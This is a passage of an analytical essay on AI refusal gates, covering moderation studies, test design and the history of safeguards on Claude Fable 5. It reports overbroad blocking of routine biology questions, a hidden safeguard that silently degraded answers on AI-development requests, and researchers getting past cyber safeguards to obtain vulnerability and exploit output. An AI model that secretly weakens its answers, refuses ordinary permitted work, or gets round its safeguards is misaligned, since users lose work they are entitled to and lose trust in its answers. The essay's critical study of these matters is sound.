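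The 75.4% includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or legal routes. Sending a tenant to a housing authority could be better advice than explaining how to evade the policy, so not all of these replies were failures. The assistant also hears only one side of the dispute and can't verify it. The test cases made the injustice obvious, which it rarely is in real disputes.

An operator's ordinary measurements would miss this kind of error. If the operator's rule forbids all help with evading regulations, reviewers who apply it will count each of these refusals as correct. An appeal is one of the few ways to find out that the rule needs an exception. Pattison and colleagues also say that secrecy and the denial of appeal can make the application of a sound rule unfair. An operator who blocks a request without naming the rule or allowing an appeal is open to both objections.

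### Whether explanations change what people do next

The best evidence on behaviour comes from social media, where moderators have removed posts for years and researchers can follow what users post afterwards. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million posts on Reddit, a site made up of many separately moderated communities, and found that users who got an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for an operator who can't have a person write each message.

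The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business reported a similar result in 2026 from about 10,000 Reddit users. Users whose posts were removed later broke fewer rules, and the association was stronger when moderators explained the removal.

These studies are observational. Moderators may explain removals more often to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and such people would probably improve anyway. Communities that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules. Jhaver and colleagues used regression models, which can adjust only for differences the researchers recorded.

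Later removals can also fall because users get better at evading detection. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) note in *Who, Why, and How* that it is unclear whether people who stay after an explanation are following the rules or have learned to get around them. Their study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit counted users as compliant if they kept posting and moderators seldom acted against them again, so users who had learned to avoid detection would count as compliant too. A refusal gate would have the same problem if the operator used later blocks to measure later violations.

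Zhou and colleagues also found that longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. This is consistent with the argument for short messages in the most serious categories. However, only 33 of the 480 interactions they tested between wording and circumstances remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and moderators had not chosen their wording at random.

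*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* reports a study of 412 million Facebook comments, which found that deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking. The chance of deletion jumped when a comment's score reached a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold should be almost alike, so a difference in what their writers did next was probably due to the deletion. An operator could compare exchanges on either side of an AI assistant's refusal threshold in the same way. That would measure the effect of refusing, but it couldn't show which refusal message works best.

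Reddit and Facebook users also want other people to see what they write, which gives them a reason to learn the local rules. Someone who privately asks an assistant for help with a forbidden task wants the answer and may not care about the rules. People who make honest mistakes are more alike in the two settings, so explanations may help them in much the same way. Many of them will still disagree with the decision. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, and only 18% accepted that it was appropriate.

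### A randomised test

An operator can test whether a refusal message works by randomly assigning users to different versions. One group might see "I can't help with that" and the other the message about the safeguard, with the same gate and threshold for both. Each user should see the same version throughout. The first outcome is abandonment, which here means the user sends nothing more about the task within a day.

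If 40% of users abandon the task after the bare refusal, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 35%, the number of refusals needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.35. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The answer is about 1,470 refusals per group, or 2,940 in all. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the gate needs about 5.9 million exchanges to produce that many. A service with a million exchanges a day would finish in six days, and one with 10,000 a day would need about 19 months.

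To detect a smaller effect, such as a fall from 40% to 38%, the operator would need far more traffic, about 9,300 refusals per group, or 37 million exchanges. The formula also assumes that refusals are independent, so the operator should count only each user's first refusal. Later refusals are worth recording separately, because Nahar and colleagues found that explanations helped less when refusals were frequent.

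Lower abandonment isn't always good, because the operator wants the pupil to keep trying but wants the person seeking the gas to give up. Suppose 44% of the blocked requests are violations, as with the higher threshold in the million-exchange example, and the new message affects only the people wrongly refused. If abandonment among them fell by five percentage points, the overall rate would fall by 2.8 points, and detecting that would take about 4,800 refusals per group.

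Having reviewers label the blocked exchanges, then analysing the false refusals separately, is more efficient and takes about 2,650 refusals per group. Reviewers should label each exchange as it stood before the refusal message appeared, without knowing which version the user saw, so that the message can't affect the labels and the two groups remain comparable.

Three other outcomes would show more than satisfaction ratings do:

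- **Successful rewording** means that a wrongly refused user asks again and gets a useful answer. Reviewers have to check the second request, because a violator who rewords a request and gets an answer looks the same in the logs.
- **Appeals upheld** should be a share of all false refusals. If 800 people are wrongly refused, 60 appeal and 54 win, the operator has upheld 90% of appeals but put right fewer than 7% of the errors.
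- **Repeat violations** are later requests that really break the rule. Reviewers need to look for them in unflagged traffic as well, since a user who has learned to get past the gate will have fewer blocks.

The operator can also test several parts of the message at once, for example by showing the category to a random half of users and, independently, offering an appeal to a random half. All 2,940 refusals then count towards both comparisons. This works well if each part has about the same effect with or without the other. Finding out whether the two parts work better together would take a much larger test.

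A test large enough to measure abandonment may be too small to test the probing argument. Suppose 5% of violators eventually get an answer after a bare refusal, and the operator wants to know if a fuller message raises this to 8%. Detecting that increase would take about 1,060 violators per group, but at a precision of 44%, 1,470 refusals include only about 650. At the lower threshold, where precision is 8.7%, they include fewer than 130. Finding no significant increase in successful violations would therefore be weak evidence that the fuller message is safe.

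Violators can also open several accounts, see both messages and combine what they learn, which would hide any difference between the groups. For grave harms, letting more real violations through to measure them would be unacceptable anyway. The operator could instead pay outside testers to attack a copy of the gate, randomly assign each tester one version of the message, and compare how many attempts each group needs to get through.

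## How the gate on Claude Fable 5 was set, disclosed and changed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched off some of its safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, and Anthropic put classifiers in front of it for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

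When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that this fallback happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Developers who called the model from their own programs got a refusal by default, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes, but could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

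If a session averages 20 queries, fallbacks in 5% of sessions mean that between 0.25% of queries (one fallback per affected session) and 5% (every query in those sessions) fall back. Even 0.25% is five times the rate at which Anthropic's cascade had flagged queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A wider safety margin

Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. On Fable 5, most requests about biology and chemistry fell back. Anthropic worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did. Gene therapy researchers need such predictions, but someone designing a dangerous virus could use them too.

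Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the safety margin for cybersecurity, which was much larger than at any earlier launch. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Besides catching more violations, a wide margin limits what people gain by slightly misleading the classifier. For example, the company might want to stop requests that score above 0.80 but set the threshold at 0.20. If a disguise lowered every score by 0.30, a probably harmless request would get through because its score would fall from 0.45 to 0.15, but the gate would still block a dangerous request whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.60.

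In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
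| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analyzing malware | Allow |

The text of a request often doesn't show which category it belongs to. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ mainly in who is doing it and with whose permission. When a model searches for vulnerabilities, the category also depends on what it finds and whether other models could have found it, so a programmer's request for a code review could fall into either category.

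The low-risk category also makes errors harder to count. If the gate blocks a harmless scan of a public website, the user gets a false refusal, but Anthropic intended the block. A company that counted only unintended blocks would report fewer errors than its users experience.

### Launching early with a strict gate

Anthropic's main defense was that a strict gate let it release the model sooner. It wrote in August that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". In the meantime, programmers and lawyers could use a stronger model, and biologists whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8 still had the model available before the launch.

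This is a good argument if the strict gate is temporary. Anthropic narrowed the biology gate on August 7, about two months after launch, so users with everyday biology questions may have waited about as long as they would have for a later release, while most other users did not have to wait. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in launching early. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

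Critics cited questions that the gate caught. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist reports asking "What is protein?" the day after launch and getting a fallback, though the same question later got a normal response. According to the Italian technology site ilSoftware.it, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. In July, NDTV Profit (2026) collected complaints that the gate had caught questions about mitochondria, how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and the main unanswered questions in cancer research. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

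These complaints can't show how often the gate made mistakes, because people tend to post the most absurd examples. Anthropic had announced that most biology requests would fall back, so these cases weren't malfunctions in the ordinary sense. The critics were objecting to the rule's breadth and safety margin. A more accurate classifier trained on the same rule would still have caught many of these questions.

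In July, users saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work in coding, cybersecurity or biology. This was a fairly candid admission that the gate makes mistakes, and it contained no accusation against the user. But because the wording covered all three subjects, users couldn't tell from the notice alone which one had caused the fallback.

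### What outsiders measured

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test that has not been peer-reviewed, sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gate blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
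| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The gate blocked 72% of the 60 questions in biology, chemistry and medicine, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the other 60. The overall rate of 36% therefore depends on the choice of subjects. The test doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because most sessions don't consist of biology exam questions.

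The write-up emphasizes that the gate blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. With only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if the true block rates were equal. The high-school biology result is more convincing than the comparison. The gate blocked all 15 questions, which makes a true block rate below about 82% unlikely if the questions were typical. The write-up warns that all these figures are a snapshot, since Anthropic can change the classifier at any time.

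The test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each blocked request returned an error, with no answer from Opus 4.8. The error message read that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", which was misleading when the question was about giraffes. According to the write-up, such an error can also halt a larger job that several AI agents are working on together.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how professional evaluators scored tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, found that about 8% of its tasks fell back to Opus 4.8 and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

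The choice made little difference to Vals AI's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions. This supports Anthropic's decision to fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing, at least for exam questions that the weaker model can answer.

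On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task and recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A notice that works for a person reading a chat may be easy to miss when a program receives the answer.

Data retention was an obstacle as well as the gate. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests in order to keep its questions private.

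### The safeguard that gave no notice

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard, for requests to help develop frontier language models, the most capable ones. Anthropic's original system card, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, gave as examples the software used to train such models and the design of chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but the safeguard would make its answers less effective without notifying the user.

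Anthropic listed several ways of doing this, including changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and training the model a small amount more. According to the passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic was concerned that Claude could help other companies build powerful AI systems faster, without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would keep Claude from helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

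*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic told developers why it had hidden the safeguard. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives.

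There is some logic to hiding the gate. Someone who sees a fallback knows to reword the request, so a visible gate must also block some content close to what it is meant to stop, whereas someone who gets a poor answer may blame the model and give up. But secrecy makes errors worse for harmless users. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that people can work around a false refusal they can see but can't detect a silent one. They might spend days building on a deliberately weakened answer.

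If a hidden safeguard acting on a harmless request is ten times as bad as a mistaken refusal, and a missed violation is still as bad as 999 such refusals, the cost rule puts the threshold for acting at about 0.01 instead of 0.001. A hidden safeguard therefore needs much stronger evidence before it acts. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives was also hard to check without complaints from users.

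The same author doubted that the target could be as narrow as Anthropic suggested. Code that coordinates training across several processors looks much the same whether someone is building a frontier system or a small model for their own product. If the request doesn't mention the scale, a classifier has little evidence to tell the two apart.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way. He also said that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is misaligned. Other critics worried that academics could no longer trust their tests of the model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

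Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected instead that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing. He proposed that the leading company agree not to use its own model for this work, while others keep access. That would address the concern about the pace of AI development more directly, but not the concern about developers with weaker safeguards.

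### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on the evening of June 10, the day after the launch. It apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. Developers' programs would receive a reason for each refusal. The company corrected the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in its list of revisions.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its terms of service and national security. A spokesperson gave the example of a foreign adversary using Claude to improve its own chips. Disclosure answered the objection about undetectable errors but not Howard's objection about power. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

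The spokesperson also warned Goldman that users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic attributed this to new threats, but its argument for secrecy suggests another reason. If a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, it probably needs a wider margin and will stop more harmless requests, though it is unclear how many more. Many users would still be better off with a visible safeguard, because they could see the mistake and take the work to another model.

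### The suspension and a stricter cyber gate

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

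Anthropic says the failure was minor. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had reached only the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to do harm.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. If the behavior was as harmless as Anthropic believed, the classifier prevented little direct harm in return for these extra false refusals. But the earlier failure had led to a suspension of almost three weeks. A missed violation can therefore lead the government to act against an operator, which is a reason to choose a stricter gate than the direct harm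 alone would justify.

### The biology update

In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, but now to the newer Claude Opus 5. The pupil's question about how mustard gas injures the lungs could either reach Fable 5 or fall back, because it concerns both school biology and toxicology.

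The 85% figure is good evidence that the gate now intervenes much less often in biology. It doesn't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of a more accurate classifier, and it includes any fallbacks that were correct.

We also can't tell from the 85% reduction whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests. Suppose the old one stopped 1,000 biology requests, of which 980 were harmless and 20 were dangerous. After an 85% reduction, the new one would stop 150. Those could include all 20 dangerous requests, which would be a great improvement, or only ten, which would mean that half now get through. Anthropic's assurance that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content is consistent with either result. Testing both classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests and publishing the share each one catches would help settle the question.

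The 85% average drop in fallbacks may also make little difference to the people who get the most of them. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, so a virologist might notice hardly any change even if a student now sees almost no fallbacks.

Outsiders could check part of the claim by repeating the exam test, whose questions and code are meant to be reusable. If fallbacks fell by 85%, the gate would block about six of the test's 60 biology, chemistry and medicine questions instead of 43. But exam questions can't measure how many violations the gate misses.

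Those are hard to establish from outside, as a dispute over the distillation classifier shows. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. If he was right, the classifier had missed a serious violation. But Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, thought Fable 5 had not been available long enough for anyone to collect the data, train a model and release it.

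### Different gates for later models

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, a less restrictive gate. Biology and chemistry questions don't fall back to another model, because the company considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those subjects. Cybersecurity requests go through a cascade like the one described earlier, and flagged ones go to Opus 4.8. Users can have the model scan source code for vulnerabilities but not write exploits. This fits the cost rule, since a missed violation does less harm when the model is less dangerous.

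The classifiers for Opus 5 also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, and any of these can trigger a fallback. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous request in a document, but a user who gives a harmless instruction could also get a fallback because of something in a file they haven't read.

In July, Anthropic still planned to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other models couldn't find. In September, it extended the permission to search source code to the next version, Fable 5.1. According to that model's system card, its safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky exchanges as before.

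### Verified access

A company can also ask users to verify their identity, which gives it information that the request doesn't contain. This is most useful for high-risk dual-use work, where the same question may come from a security team or a criminal. If few verified users have harmful purposes, the lower base rate also justifies a higher threshold for them.

At launch in June, Mythos 5 was available only to existing partners that defend important software, and Anthropic promised a similar program for biologists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the first participants had joined, while other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models. In early September, the consultancy IntuitionLabs described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only. Professional biologists therefore waited longer to get past the gate than ordinary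 users waited for the August update.

By mid-November 2026, life scientists and security teams could both apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again the same model with different safeguards. The life sciences program applies more permissive safeguards for biology rather than removing them. By default, Anthropic also requires users of Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some organizations may not be able to accept. Anthropic plans to let customers store the data themselves and run the automated monitoring there.

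The same page gives a rough idea of how much performance users lose to Fable's gate. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This gap of 0.7 percentage points is small, but the page reports results only for Mythos 5.2 in cybersecurity and protein design, where the gate would probably matter most.

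Verification only partly remedies false refusals. It can confirm that someone works in a laboratory, but not what they intend to do with an answer. It also doesn't help people without a suitable organization to vouch for them, such as independent researchers and hobbyists. The pupil writing about mustard gas can't join either program, so whether their question reaches Fable still depends on the classifier.
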